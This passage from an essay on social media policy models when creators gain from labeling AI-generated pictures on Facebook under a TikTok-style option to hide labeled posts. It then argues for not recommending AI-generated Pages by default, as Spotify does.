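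A setting like TikTok's is a reasonable compromise, though it isn't free of the incentive problem. Suppose a share s of the people to whom Facebook would recommend the lighthouse picture choose to hide labeled posts. Using the earlier formula's r (recommended share of views), p (chance of detection) and d (share of recommended views already had), the label costs s × r of the picture's views, and leaving it off costs p × r × (1 − d). The r cancels, so labeling pays as long as

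s < p × (1 − d)

With the same values as before, that is 15%. Creators still do better by labeling if one person in ten uses the setting, but if one in four does, they do better by hiding their use of AI, unless Meta catches them more often or sooner, or adds an account limit. The calculation leaves out people who see the label and scroll on, though many of them may also be people who would use the setting.

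Facebook would have a stronger case for copying Spotify when dealing with AI-generated Pages. Hiding an invented person through months of posts is harder than hiding the origin of one picture, and whoever runs a Page with an established following has more to lose. Not recommending such Pages by default would also spare the photographer whose lighthouse photo was wrongly labeled and the council with its flood warning, because neither has built a Page around an invented person.
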